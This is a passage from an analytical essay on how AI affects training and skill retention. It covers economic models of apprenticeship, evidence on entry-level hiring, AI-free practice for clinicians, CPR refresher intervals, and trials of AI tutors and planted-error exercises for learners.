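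Garicano and Rayo's main result is that AI's effect on training depends on the ratio of an expert's output to that of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI. If the ratio is above *e* (about 2.72), training is at least as profitable as it was before AI. If it is lower, training gets shorter and may be less profitable than before, and further advances in AI could make it unprofitable altogether. An earlier version of the paper compared the expert with AI working alone, which is nearly the same comparison.

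A simplified example shows where *e* comes from. Suppose a trainee works for nothing, can leave at any time to sell what they know, and discounts future income at 10 per cent a year. With *t* years of training left, becoming an expert at the end is worth e^(−0.1t) times as much as being one already. The employer can teach the trainee enough to produce that fraction of an expert's output, but a trainee who was taught more would leave. Over *T* years of training, the employer gains T × e^(−0.1T) times an expert's annual output, in today's money. This gain is greatest when *T* is 10 years, which means the trainee starts at 1/e, or 37 per cent, of an expert's output.

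If AI can do the work of someone above that level, the trainee has to start higher up, and less knowledge is left to exchange for work:

| Level of work AI can do, as a share of an expert's output | Length of training | Employer's gain, in years of an expert's output |
|---|---|---|
| 37% or less | 10 years | 3.7 |
| 50% | 6.9 years | 3.5 |
| 80% | 2.2 years | 1.8 |
| 95% | 0.5 years | 0.5 |

The employer also has to spend time teaching, so a gain of half a year's output may not justify training. But if AI also doubled an expert's output, work at 80 per cent of the expert's old output would be only 40 per cent of the new output. Training would then last about nine years and earn the employer more than it did before AI.

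Nobody seems to have measured this ratio across whole professions, so we can't yet tell from the model which kinds of training are in danger. The model also treats routine work mainly as something juniors give in exchange for training. If they learn from that work too, as Karamanis argues they do from debugging, automating it removes part of their training as well as what they exchange for it.

### Fewer places with the best teachers

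A profession could lose skill even if every beginner still found a job. In *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, Ide (2025) models an economy in which people work first as novices and then as experts. Each novice works for one expert and ends up exactly as skilled as that expert. Novices would like to pay to work with the best experts, but they have no savings and can't borrow against future earnings, so the most they can do is work for free.

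A hypothetical profession has 12 novices and four experts, whose skill levels are 100, 80, 60 and 40. At first each expert needs four novices for routine work, so the best three experts employ all 12, and the novices' teachers have an average skill level of 80. Then a machine takes over a quarter of the routine work. Each expert now needs only three novices, so the fourth expert can hire the remaining three. All 12 novices still have jobs, and output rises because four experts are working instead of three. But the average skill level of the novices' teachers falls to 70, and the novices will be worse teachers in turn.

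Ide's main result is that automation can raise output at first but slow later growth, because experts who replace novices with machines don't fully account for what those novices would have earned, and taught others, after learning from them. The effect on growth reverses if automation lets the best experts take on so much more work that they need more novices in total.

The model assumes that novices learn only from the expert they work for, though Ide also examines versions where people can learn on their own. As evidence that experienced colleagues matter, Ide cites a study of one large company by Emanuel and others, in which younger engineers received more feedback and later wrote better code when they sat near experienced ones. There is little direct evidence that AI is moving beginners to weaker teachers. Ide mentions anecdotal reports of graduates taking jobs at smaller firms that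 used to struggle to attract them.

### Entry-level jobs since 2022

The best-known evidence on entry-level jobs comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026). They used records from the US payroll company ADP, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month at firms present in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. They ranked occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could help with, then compared employment since November 2022, when ChatGPT came out.

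Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 per cent in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grew by about 10 per cent in the rest. Employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the others. Only about half of this gap comes from falling employment, and the remainder comes from growth in the other occupations. By the same measure, the gap was 15 per cent in July 2025. Older workers showed no comparable gap, and total employment at these firms rose.

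Two details fit the idea that AI is replacing junior work. The gap comes mainly from reduced hiring, not from more young people leaving or losing their jobs, and the falls are concentrated in occupations where people mostly hand tasks to AI instead of working on them with it.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues nevertheless call their results descriptive and don't claim that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when they account for how much education each occupation requires, and some of the difference between occupations began before ChatGPT. The gap is also larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. Their ADP sample has too many large firms and too many exposed occupations to represent the whole economy.

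Evidence from other countries is mixed:

- **France.** The Banque de France (2026), in *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people*, reported that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022. It found no discernible fall in total headcount.
- **Canada.** Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026). Youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI.
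- **Britain.** SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, says that other researchers have found negative effects on the hiring of exposed young workers in both the UK and the US.
- **Denmark.** Friebel, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pyramids, Diamonds, and Oscillations*, cite a study in which early-career employment declined, but firms that adopted AI mostly reorganised tasks and did not cut staff.

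The Canadian result suggests that AI may not explain every fall in youth hiring, since employers may also be responding to a weak economy. The American and French results make it fairly likely that something is reducing opportunities for beginners, particularly in occupations exposed to AI, but it is uncertain how much of that reduction is due to AI.

### Never-skilling among people who are never hired

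Fewer junior jobs would cause never-skilling even if nobody used AI badly. Someone who can't get a job as a junior accountant doesn't get to practise on real accounts, however carefully they used AI as a student. In the earlier model of practice and forgetting, their *p* is close to zero for the parts of the job learned only at work.

Tests of individual trainees would miss a fall in the number of future senior practitioners caused by hiring fewer juniors. Suppose a profession hires 1,000 juniors a year, and 400 of them are senior practitioners eight years later. If it cuts hiring to 800 and the same share succeed, then eight years later it will gain 320 new seniors a year instead of 400. The 800 might be just as skilled as earlier juniors, in which case a study that tested them would find no harm. Whether 320 is too few depends on how much senior work remains. If AI takes over enough of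 it, the profession may not need the other 80, who could have learned something more useful elsewhere.

So far, demand for experienced people seems to be holding up. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* that employment grew among experienced workers in occupations that depend heavily on tacit knowledge. Today's juniors would eventually replace these workers.

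Friebel and colleagues explain why firms might not prevent a shortage of senior workers. In their basic model, juniors do useful work and later become seniors. But a firm can always hire seniors from outside at the market wage, so the number of juniors it hires this year doesn't affect its profits next year. When AI makes workers more productive, firms may stop hiring juniors for a while. Seniors then become scarce, and firms hire juniors in large numbers again. People who looked for their first job during the freeze become a "lost cohort", and those who enter after them benefit from the shortage.

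The recovery might be slower than this suggests, because juniors in the model have a fixed chance of becoming seniors once they have work, whether or not anyone experienced is there to teach them. If beginners learn from experts, as Ide assumes, a profession that let its senior ranks shrink would have fewer teachers when it started hiring again.

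## Training that keeps an existing skill

Keeping people in practice takes time and money, so an organisation can't do it for every skill that a machine takes over. At the conference Tanner reported on, Eric Poon of Duke Health asked, "what are the skills that we need to retain?" Kevin Crowston, an information scientist quoted by Scientific American, hopes that people who know about deskilling will think about which skills to maintain and which to leave to AI.

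### Choosing which skills to keep

Four questions help with this choice:

- How often does the machine fail, or is it unavailable?
- How much harm follows if people can't do the task well without it?
- How fast does the skill fade, and how fast can people relearn it?
- Do people need the skill to check the machine's work?

A machine can be unavailable even when it still works. Cognitive World's *Deskilling Healthcare* (2025) describes how the whole computer network of the Beth Israel Deaconess hospital system in Boston went down for four days in November 2002. Any AI that depended on the network would have gone down with it. A hospital may also stop using a program, as Stanford's did with CADe. Natali and colleagues use the term "system embrittlement" for the growing vulnerability of organisations whose staff have forgotten how to work without AI.

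People can relearn a skill only if they get enough warning. AccComp's accountants had months to work out how to do depreciation by hand again, and the US Naval Academy could rebuild its navigation course from textbooks, but a pilot has only seconds to respond when the autopilot disconnects.

The last question matters even if the machine never breaks down, because people may have to check its work every day. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a guide for people who perform ultrasound scans, warns that operators who aren't competent without AI may not recognise when it is wrong. The guide acknowledges that there is no direct evidence of deskilling among ultrasound operators so far.

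The answers differ greatly between recognising polyps and remembering the exact syntax of a programming library:

| Question | Recognising polyps without CADe | Remembering exact syntax without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Failure or absence | Common: the software gives many false alarms, and some clinics don't have it | Occasional, and the documentation is still there |
| Harm | A missed adenoma may become cancer, though most don't | Usually a short delay |
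| Fading and relearning | Speed of fading unclear; a patient can't wait for the doctor to relearn | Probably fades fast, but a programmer can look it up |
| Needed for checking | Yes, to judge each box the software draws | Rarely, because the computer rejects most syntax errors |

An endoscopist should therefore keep the first skill, but a programmer can lose the second. Programmers still need to be able to find faults in code to decide whether to approve what an AI system has written.

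Doctors would still have decisions to make even if a machine diagnosed better than they did. In UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026), the physicians Parsons and Rodman argue that doctors must remain accountable for treatment, which involves weighing a patient's circumstances and accepting risk. This is a good reason to keep doctors skilled at judging treatments. It is less clear how much diagnostic skill they need to take responsibility for a decision based on a machine's diagnosis.

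### Practice with AI switched off

Clinicians and aviation experts, including flight-safety staff at Lufthansa, wrote *Flight rules for clinical AI* to adapt airlines' methods for hospitals. They propose that practising clinicians handle a minimum number of cases without AI. The results would also provide a baseline for detecting a decline in skill.

They don't say how large the quota should be. The earlier model of practice and forgetting gives a rough idea, though its numbers are invented. In that model, skill settles at 0.83 for someone who does every case by hand and at 0.33 for someone who only supervises the machine. Doing a fifth of cases by hand would raise *p*, the amount of useful practice, from 0.01 to 0.028, and skill would settle at 0.58, which prevents half of the loss. Doing half of the cases by hand would raise the level only to 0.73, so the first few cases done by hand preserve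 the most skill.

Pilots are encouraged to fly by hand when the weather is good and the workload is low, which is safe but gives them little practice at difficult flying. Doctors who could choose when to switch off the AI might also pick the easy patients. A schedule set in advance would prevent this and make their unaided results easier to compare with their AI-assisted ones.

A minimum-practice rule can also be too weak to preserve much skill, as the landing requirement for airline pilots seems to be. A hospital should therefore set its minimum by testing how well people perform after different amounts of practice.

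*Flight rules for clinical AI* also suggests monitoring how often clinicians agree with the AI. Frequent agreement could mean that they accept whatever it suggests, or that both are usually right. A hospital would learn more from how often clinicians agreed with the AI in cases where it turned out to be wrong.

Another proposal is to use "surprise breaks" from AI to find out whether staff can work safely without it. These are more realistic than a scheduled test, but riskier for patients if the staff are not ready.

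Marchi and Corbetta (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology*, surveyed 118 specialists in ten countries who perform lung procedures. Of these, 84 per cent saw a need for AI-free training sessions and 70 per cent supported formal rules such as a minimum number of procedures without AI. The survey measured opinions in a field that had barely begun to use AI, so it shows that specialists might accept such rules but not that the rules work. The paper also cites a US requirement for minimum hours of manual flying as a precedent, but US regulators only encourage manual flying on ordinary flights.

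### Simulators and rare failures

Ordinary work with the AI off gives little practice at rare emergencies, so people need simulators to prepare for them. *Flight rules for clinical AI* reports that the European Union requires pilots to spend 48 hours in simulators every three years. Some eye surgeons practise for vitreous loss, when the gel inside the eye escapes during an operation, but hospitals mostly organise these drills ad hoc. The paper recommends simulations in which the AI fails, followed by a discussion of when the clinicians should have trusted or overridden it.

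Simulator training works less well if people know what is coming. *Training Pilots for Unexpected Events* (Landman, van Oorschot and colleagues, 2018) compared predictable training with training in which the problems varied and came without warning. Landman told Inside Science that pilots who had the unpredictable training did better in a surprise test. An experiment of the same design, described in the thesis *Using Unpredictability and Variety in Pilot Training to Improve Performance*, had only 21 pilots and gave each group only half an hour of flight time in training. Landman's result fits the earlier Boeing 747 experiment with surprise emergencies, but such small experiments can't show how long the benefit lasts.

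Short refresher sessions may be enough to maintain skill at some tasks. *What should I do now?* describes a virtual-reality refresher for 24 trainee chemical technicians, who then made fewer errors and responded faster in emergency scenarios. Ruhr University Bochum (2022) announced a review of research on complex skills in which even minor refreshers had an effect. People also kept their skills longer if they had more experience and motivation, or had received feedback while learning.

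### How often people need a refresher

The best evidence on the timing of training comes from training in cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), which combines chest compressions with breaths for a person whose heart has stopped. Many health workers learn CPR but rarely use it, and a manikin with sensors can measure how well they do it.

The American Heart Association's *Part 12* (2025), its guidelines on teaching resuscitation, says that CPR skills often decline within three months of a course, but people typically retrain only every one to two years. In seven randomised trials, short "booster" sessions every one to six months generally produced better results than no boosters. The guidelines recommend boosters after a one-off course but do not set an interval.

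For *Optimal training frequency for acquisition and retention of high-quality CPR skills* (2019), Anderson and colleagues randomly assigned participants to practise CPR every 1, 3, 6 or 12 months. In each session, participants did two minutes of CPR with feedback up to three times, stopping if they reached an "excellent" standard. This required at least 90 per cent of compressions to have the right depth and speed and to let the chest fully rise again. After a year, 58 per cent of those who practised monthly met the standard, compared with 26, 21 and 15 per cent of those who practised every 3, 6 and 12 months.

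Monthly practice clearly looks best, but the monthly group also practised the most in total. According to the American Heart Association, more frequent boosters reduced attendance, apparently in this same trial, so the 167 people analysed may include only the keener members of the monthly group.

Oermann, Krusmark and colleagues (2020), in *Training interval in cardiopulmonary resuscitation*, gave every group four sessions and varied only the time between them. Their 475 participants were first-year nursing students, of whom 396 finished. All already had a CPR certificate, yet the average score at the start was well below the pass mark of 75 per cent. These are the average scores on the tests at the start of the first and fourth sessions:

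| Time between sessions | Compressions, first and fourth | Breaths, first and fourth |
|---|---|---|
| One day | 62%, 90% | 18%, 88% |
| One week | 55%, 88% | 16%, 85% |
| One month | 55%, 83% | 18%, 78% |
| Three months | 60%, 81% | 23%, 68% |

Daily training looks best here partly because the daily group had only a day to forget what they had learned, while the quarterly group had three months. The trial didn't test whether the daily group still performed well three months later. The results suggest that a few sessions close together can restore a lapsed skill, but they don't show how to maintain it afterwards.

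Other research supports longer gaps between training sessions. Silva, Couto and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of acquisition and retention of cardiopulmonary resuscitation skills*, found no difference between retraining after three months and after six, and suggested that six may be enough. *What can be learned from the literature about intervals and strategies*, a review of CPR training for children's emergencies, found no agreed interval. It reports that as little as two minutes of practice a month can help, but that frequent sessions cost more and can lead many people to drop out.

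How often people need retraining also depends on the standard they have to meet. *The Effect of “Online–Simulation–Bedside” Three-Step Teaching Method* cites a study of 205 medical students whose average retention was 90 per cent one month after training, 74 per cent after 18 months and 62 per cent after 30 months. On those figures, retraining every 18 months would keep the average above 70 per cent. But most people who practised every three months did not meet Anderson and colleagues' stricter standard.

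Hospitals can't simply apply these intervals to reading scans or finding polyps. CPR is a short physical routine, and people generally lose cognitive skills faster than physical ones. But doctors who work with AI still practise part of the task every day, whereas most people trained in CPR go months without doing it. Hospitals would need similar trials for their own tasks that randomly assign clinicians to different amounts of AI-free practice.

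### The European curriculum for endoscopy

The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy (ESGE) published its first curriculum for AI in December 2025. Mori, Kopylov and colleagues, in *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy*, set out six statements that between 90 and 99 per cent of the voting experts had supported:

1. Clinicians who use AI need basic competence in standard endoscopy.
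2. They need to understand the basic concepts of AI.
3. Educational programmes should combine teaching about AI with practice on approved systems.
4. Endoscopists should know about biases such as automation bias.
5. Training should teach them not to rely on AI alone for clinical decisions.
6. Clinics should monitor measures such as the ADR before, during and after they introduce AI.

The last statement describes the main requirement for maintaining competence. Mori and colleagues add that a clinic may consider withdrawing the AI if monitoring reveals unwanted effects. They also suggest that clinics might need a "washout period" without AI to observe what endoscopists can do alone.

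The washout is essential for detecting deskilling, because the ADR with the software running measures only assisted performance. But a washout could miss a temporary problem. If doctors pay less attention only on AI-free days between days with AI, as may have happened in Poland, they might recover once the software has been off for a while. A clinic should therefore measure the ADR separately on occasional AI-free days and during longer breaks.

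The curriculum sets no minimum number of AI-free colonoscopies, no interval for retesting and no threshold at which a fall in performance should prompt action. The experts had little evidence for such numbers. They found no prospective studies of the training questions, so they relied on expert opinion, and they voted in February 2025, six months before the Polish results came out. They also acknowledge that there is no established way to eliminate the biases described in the fourth statement.

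### Why one doctor's figures are not enough

Monitoring each doctor's ADR sounds straightforward, but chance affects it too much. Suppose a clinic wants to detect a fall as large as the one in Poland, from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. It accepts a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm when nothing has changed, and wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real fall of this size. The standard formula gives the number of unassisted colonoscopies needed in each period:

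n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.284 × 0.716 + 0.224 × 0.776) / (0.284 − 0.224)² ≈ 820

The 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent risk and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent chance. A doctor who does 250 colonoscopies a year would take more than three years to do the 820 needed for each period. To detect a fall half as large, from 28.4 to 25.4 per cent, the doctor would need about 3,400 colonoscopies in each period.

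Ten such doctors together would reach 820 colonoscopies in about four months. If they then switched off the AI for only a fifth of their patients, the second period would take about 20 months. Pooled results can't show which doctors have declined, and a change in patients can look like a change in skill. Doctors also differ, so a clinic would need more colonoscopies if a different mix of doctors worked in each period.

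Standard test videos are a more practical way to check individuals, because everyone sees the same polyps and the examiners know how many there are. Suppose a doctor takes the test before using CADe and again a year later. For every 100 clips containing a polyp, she now misses 12 polyps that she found the first time and finds 2 that she had missed. About 110 such clips, which she could probably watch in an afternoon, would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting this change.

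*Flight rules for clinical AI* notes that the UK's diabetic eye screening programme regularly tests the people who grade its images, whereas most doctors face no such test after their specialty exams. But a video test can't measure how well an endoscopist steers the camera, and people concentrate harder when they know they're being tested. Clinics would therefore still need the pooled figures to see how endoscopists perform on ordinary days.

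### Is it fair to patients to switch the AI off?

If AI improves care, a patient whose doctor switches it off for practice may be worse off. In the pooled trials of CADe, doctors found adenomas in 8 more patients per 100 with the software than without it. A doctor who did 50 colonoscopies a year without it might therefore find no adenoma in about four patients in whom the software would have helped find one. Those patients would bear a risk for the benefit of people the doctor treats later.

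This objection is weaker for colonoscopy than it appears. Mori and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of non-randomised studies in which CADe did not improve detection in everyday practice. CADe's effect on deaths from bowel cancer is still unknown. *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* reports that doctors using AI remove 39 per cent more hyperplastic polyps, most of which are harmless, so some patients have unnecessary removals. Many clinics still work without CADe, and a patient examined without it gets a standard colonoscopy.

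The objection is stronger where AI has clearly improved care, as in the Swedish breast-screening trial. A clinic would find it hard to justify giving some women less effective screening just to keep its radiologists in practice. Radiologists can instead practise on old mammograms whose outcomes are known. The clinic can also plant AI errors in these old cases, which would be unacceptable with patients being screened.

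Recordings are less useful for colonoscopy, where the doctor has to expose the lining as well as recognise what is on it, and even less useful for open surgery. Simulators can provide some of the missing practice. If a skill is worth keeping and people can't practise it realistically otherwise, some work without AI on real patients may be justified, provided that an experienced colleague is present and patients know about it and can refuse.

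Another option is to have the doctor record a judgement before seeing the AI's output. The software can analyse a scan in the background and show its answer afterwards. The patient still benefits from the AI, and the doctor practises on every case. BMJ recommends that doctors form a first thought alone, because those who always start from the AI's answer may become "fluent in editing but less practised in reasoning from scratch".

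Requiring doctors to answer before they see the AI's suggestion takes longer than having them confirm it, so some of the time that AI saves is lost. A hurried doctor may enter a token answer just to see the AI's. Committing first may also make doctors stick to their own answer when the AI is right, a tendency that Mori and colleagues call conservatism bias. A hospital could limit the extra time by requiring a first answer in only one case in five, and drop the requirement in emergencies.

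The method is harder to use during a colonoscopy because the camera keeps moving. Software could delay each box by a second or two to give the endoscopist a chance to spot the polyp first, but the polyp might have left the screen by then. It would be safer for the endoscopist to inspect each section of the bowel first without the software and then with it. That would lengthen the procedure, so a clinic might reserve it for a few patients a week.

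## Training that builds a skill in the first place

An experienced endoscopist who sees a few patients a week without AI is refreshing a skill she already has. Trainees still have to build that skill, so switching off the AI isn't enough for them. They also need the right kind of practice in a sensible order, and psychologists had studied both for decades before chatbots could suggest diagnoses.

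### What makes practice work

In 1993 Anders Ericsson, Ralf Krampe and Clemens Tesch-Römer published a study of violinists at a Berlin music academy. By age 18, the best players had practised alone for an estimated 7,400 hours, and students training as music teachers for about 3,400. The psychologists called the useful kind of practice "deliberate practice", in which the learner concentrates on a particular weakness, finds out at once what went wrong and tries again.

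The violinists estimated their hours from memory, and talented players may practise more because it goes well. In 2014, Brooke Macnamara and two colleagues pooled 88 studies and found that deliberate practice accounted for about a fifth of the differences in performance among musicians and less than 1 per cent in the professions. The definition of deliberate practice is still useful. A resident who confirms a hundred printed ECG readings a week may get almost no deliberate practice, because she never commits to a reading of her own that could turn out wrong. *Leveraging AI to Accelerate Competency-Based Education in the Health Professions* suggests using AI to provide more deliberate practice through simulated cases that target a learner's weak points and give instant feedback.

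Effort also matters, and it can make a learner look worse at first. Henry Roediger and Jeffrey Karpicke (2006) had students either reread a passage or try to recall it from memory. Doug Rohrer and Kelli Taylor (2007) gave students mathematics problems grouped by type or mixed together. These were the average scores:

| Method | At the time | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| Rereading a passage | 81% | 42% |
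| Recalling the passage from memory | 75% | 56% |
| Problems grouped by type | 89% | 20% |
| Problems mixed together | 60% | 63% |

When problems are grouped by type, students know which formula to use before they read the question. With mixed problems they have to choose the formula, as they will in an exam. A teacher who looked only at the first column would pick the worse method both times. Similarly, the plain chatbot in the Turkish high school raised practice scores and lowered exam scores.

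Difficulty helps only if the learner can overcome it. Slava Kalyuga and colleagues (2001) taught apprentices in a mechanical trade with either worked solutions or problems to solve. The apprentices learned more from worked solutions at first, but more from problems once they had some experience, an example of the expertise reversal effect mentioned earlier. A beginner solving a problem must keep the goal, the facts and several half-finished steps in mind, which leaves little attention for noticing the pattern.

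### Why "no AI until competent" is too simple

Keeping AI away from students until they are competent would deny them its explanations when they can learn most from them, and allow those explanations when they are least useful. The rule seems sensible because a student who can't diagnose a patient can't check a chatbot's diagnosis either, but it doesn't distinguish between using a chatbot to explain a solved case, to play the patient and to do the student's homework.

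In *Training Mathematicians in the Age of AI*, the mathematician Koberda (2026) draws a better line between offloading that is "premature", because doing the task is part of how the skill forms, and offloading that is "productive", because it removes drudgery without weakening the person's judgement. A first-year student can have a chatbot format a bibliography without losing anything important, but probably can't have it choose the method of proof without such a loss.

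Competence also comes one task at a time. A resident may recognise a heart attack on an ECG long before she can recognise a rare rhythm disorder. Tsim and colleagues therefore want to match AI's role to the task and the learner instead of setting one date for a whole class. Their scheme, called SCAN, has four categories:

- **Substitute:** the AI does a task that the learner doesn't know how to do and can't yet check.
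- **Complement:** the learner is already skilled, and works with the AI to do more than either could alone.
- **Aid:** the learner does the reasoning and the AI supports it.
- **Non-negotiable:** a human expert teaches the task, because it needs human judgement or because the learner would lose too much by handing it over.

The scheme's weakness is that someone has to sort the tasks. Beginners who overestimate their ability will sort them badly, so a supervisor would have to do much of the sorting. Tsim and colleagues derive testable predictions from SCAN but report no trial of it. They cite a survey in which 85.5 per cent of graduate medical trainees already used AI tools and 97.1 per cent had received no formal teaching about them. A ban would therefore come after most trainees had started using the tools.

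### Fundamentals first

A milder version of the rule is to teach the fundamentals without AI and introduce AI soon afterwards. According to *Educational Strategies for Supervision of AI Use*, a summary of the review by Abdulnour and colleagues, combining human and AI reasoning improves performance when clinicians have strong baseline skills. That is a reason to build those skills, but it doesn't show that people learn them best without AI.

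The calculator studies give some indirect support for starting without AI, because the only sign of harm was among pupils who were still learning the harder written methods. The trainees in Kraków are evidence against it, since they had CADe from the start and still found plenty of adenomas without it. But CADe only drew boxes around possible polyps, and the case for an AI-free start is probably strongest where the AI can finish the whole task.

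Rodman, Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Tool or Teammate?*, discuss how medical schools could protect time for practice without AI. They argue that accountability, rather than the AI's capability, should govern how AI enters training. On that view, a student still has to learn to make a diagnosis she can take responsibility for, even if the software makes better ones.

### Answering before the AI does

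Once students use AI, a teacher can ask them to write down their own answers before they see the AI's, as hospitals could do to keep specialists in practice. The students then have to search their memories, and if the two answers disagree, they know that at least one is wrong.

The evidence for beginners is less encouraging than the theory. *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (Krzysztof Gajos and Lena Mamykina, 2022) reports three experiments in which people made decisions about nutrition with simulated AI advice. When people saw a recommendation and an explanation before choosing, they chose better but showed no measurable learning. The result was the same when they chose first and saw the advice afterwards. They learned only in the third experiment, where the AI gave an explanation without a recommendation and they had to draw the conclusion themselves.

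Perhaps people who had already answered just checked whether they were right. If so, answering first works only when somebody makes the student think about the difference between the two answers. *Generative AI in psychiatric education* proposes doing this by having learners use the patient's history and examination to justify keeping or dropping each possible diagnosis a chatbot lists. Software could also copy the third experiment by pointing out a shadow on a scan without naming the disease. Nutrition choices are very different from medicine, though, and nobody seems to have run the same comparison with medical trainees.

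### AI that asks questions

A chatbot can also be set to ask questions and give hints. The hint-giving tutor in the Turkish trial avoided most of the harm of the plain chatbot, but its students did no better on the exam than students who used a textbook.

*Process-Constituted Intelligence* (Richardson, Varlet and colleagues, 2026) reviews the other evidence, which is mixed. In a trial by Kestin and others, students with a carefully designed AI tutor that made them do the reasoning themselves learned more in less time than students in an active classroom. The test came straight after the lesson, so it didn't measure how much they remembered later. In a small study by Clin Deffarges and others, people did better with a chatbot that simply answered their questions than with a Socratic one that taught by asking questions, because most people stopped engaging with the Socratic one.

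People may also dislike the version they learn from. *Exploring Conversational Design Choices in LLMs for Pedagogical Purposes* (2025) had university instructors try a Socratic chatbot and one that gave long narrative answers. The instructors wrote more to the Socratic chatbot and more often said it had taught them something, but only 39 per cent preferred the version they thought had taught them more. The study relied on the instructors' own opinions of what they had learned and did not test them.

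A tutor that withholds answers can discourage weaker students, and anyone with a phone can get the answer elsewhere. Richardson and colleagues know of only one adequately sized trial, the Turkish one, that compared the two kinds of assistant on later work without AI.

### Three trials of AI tutors

Three randomised trials tested AI tutors in schools and courses, with mixed results. *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (Google DeepMind, 2026) tested a tutor based on Google's Gemini model. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) studied Khan Academy's practice software with an AI tutor added. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* (Liu et al., 2026) compared sections of the same university courses with and without access to a tutor.

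| | Sierra Leone | Tennessee | US university |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting | Mathematics lessons | 18 middle schools | Courses taught by 30 instructors |
| Use of the tutor | Eight weeks, led by teachers | Available for two years, but students seldom used it | Access through the course |
| Result | Mathematics scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations | Small gains, much like those from the practice software alone | Final grades fell by 0.37 standard deviations |

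If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.26 would move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 60th, and a loss of 0.37 would move them to about the 36th.

Differences in how much students used the tutor probably explain much of the contrast between Sierra Leone and Tennessee. Suppose a tutor raises the scores of regular users by 0.26, but only one student in ten uses it regularly. The average gain across the school is then 0.026, which would be hard to detect in a trial. In Sierra Leone, the teachers made sure students used the tutor. They may also have chosen suitable work and helped students who were stuck, in which case some of the gain was due to the teachers.

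Students who would otherwise get little individual help also have more to gain from the tutor than those who already have good practice software. Google DeepMind, which was testing its own product, estimates the gain in Sierra Leone at more than a year of typical progress. Stronger students gained most, which would be surprising if explanations mainly help beginners. One guess is that they were better at asking questions.

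The university students may have let the tutor do work they would have learned from, as many did in Turkey, or time spent with the tutor may have replaced reading, classes or meetings with the instructor. Low use can't explain the result, because a tutor that students rarely open can't lower grades by much. A final grade is also a broader measure than a mathematics test and depends on how each instructor marks. To separate these explanations, researchers would need the students' conversations with the tutor and their scores on a common exam taken without it.

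### Telling learners how they have used the AI

A designer can leave all of a chatbot's answers available and show learners how they are using it. Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Designing Against Deskilling* with 704 British adults, who practised fractions and then took a short test alone. The chatbot gave guidance by default and a full answer only if someone explicitly asked for one.

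After each practice problem, some participants saw an AI-written note about their requests. It described how they had used the assistant, explained what that meant for their practice and suggested something to notice, but didn't tell them to ask for less. Others earned more points for relying less on the assistant. A correct answer was worth 10 points with no help or only guidance, 5 with an intermediate result and 1 with the full answer.

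| Help during practice | Problems where they asked for the full answer | Test score, working alone |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 65% |
| AI only | 18% | 62% |
| AI and feedback | 13% | 67% |
| AI and points | 15% | 58% |
| AI, feedback and points | 10% | 64% |

Participants in the two feedback groups scored about 66 per cent overall when working alone, compared with 60 per cent for the two AI groups without feedback. Feedback also seemed to interrupt the habit of asking for full answers. After asking for one, people asked for the next 70 per cent of the time without feedback and 56 per cent of the time with it.

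The result is promising but uncertain. The odds ratio for a correct answer in the test was 1.51, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.98 to 2.33, so the finding is statistically significant only because Maier and colleagues had planned a one-sided test. The feedback didn't make people better at judging their own knowledge, and the group with feedback alone did only about as well as people who had never had AI.

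The points may have failed because they discouraged useful help along with the harmful kind. People in that group used the assistant less, but they still mostly asked it for full answers. They also couldn't exchange the points for money, and a real reward might work differently.

Having to ask for the answer may have helped by itself. People with AI alone scored nearly as well as people without AI, and fewer than 40 per cent of them ever asked for the answer. In one of the earlier fractions trials, where the assistant simply gave answers, most people said they had used it mainly to get answers.

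### Finding planted errors

Anyone who will supervise AI needs practice at catching its mistakes. Abdulnour and colleagues cite a study in which more than a third of advanced medical students missed wrong answers from a chatbot. If a teacher plants the errors, students can learn afterwards which ones they missed, as they can't with an unnoticed error on a real ward. *From authoring to editing* proposes such an exercise for clinical notes. Students would hold a simulated consultation, let AI write it up, and search the note for omissions, invented facts and statements credited to the wrong person.

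The mathematician Glickenstein (2026), in *Mathematics Graduate Training in the Age of AI*, suggests similar tasks for doctoral students. One uses the false claim that if a sequence of functions settles down to a limit at every point, and the areas under them settle down too, then the functions must approach the limit at the same pace everywhere. The functions x, x², x³ and so on, between 0 and 1, are a counterexample. They shrink towards zero at every point below 1, and so do the areas under them, but however high the power, the function is still above one half at some points close to 1. The student then has to state a similar theorem that is true, which takes some of the same knowledge as writing a proof.

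If 10 notes out of 20 contain an error, a student who marks all 20 as faulty catches every error without reading anything, so the teacher should count false alarms too. Exercises contain far more errors than good software makes. In a study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005), people searching images for a target missed 7 per cent of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30 per cent when one image in a hundred did. A student who does well when every second note is wrong may therefore miss a much larger share of the errors on the ward. Later exercises should make errors rare, although this takes many more cases.

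No trial seems to have shown that practice with planted errors makes trainees better at catching real ones. The AI-literacy course described earlier didn't fully protect physicians from faulty advice, but it may have included little practice of this kind.

### Examinations without AI

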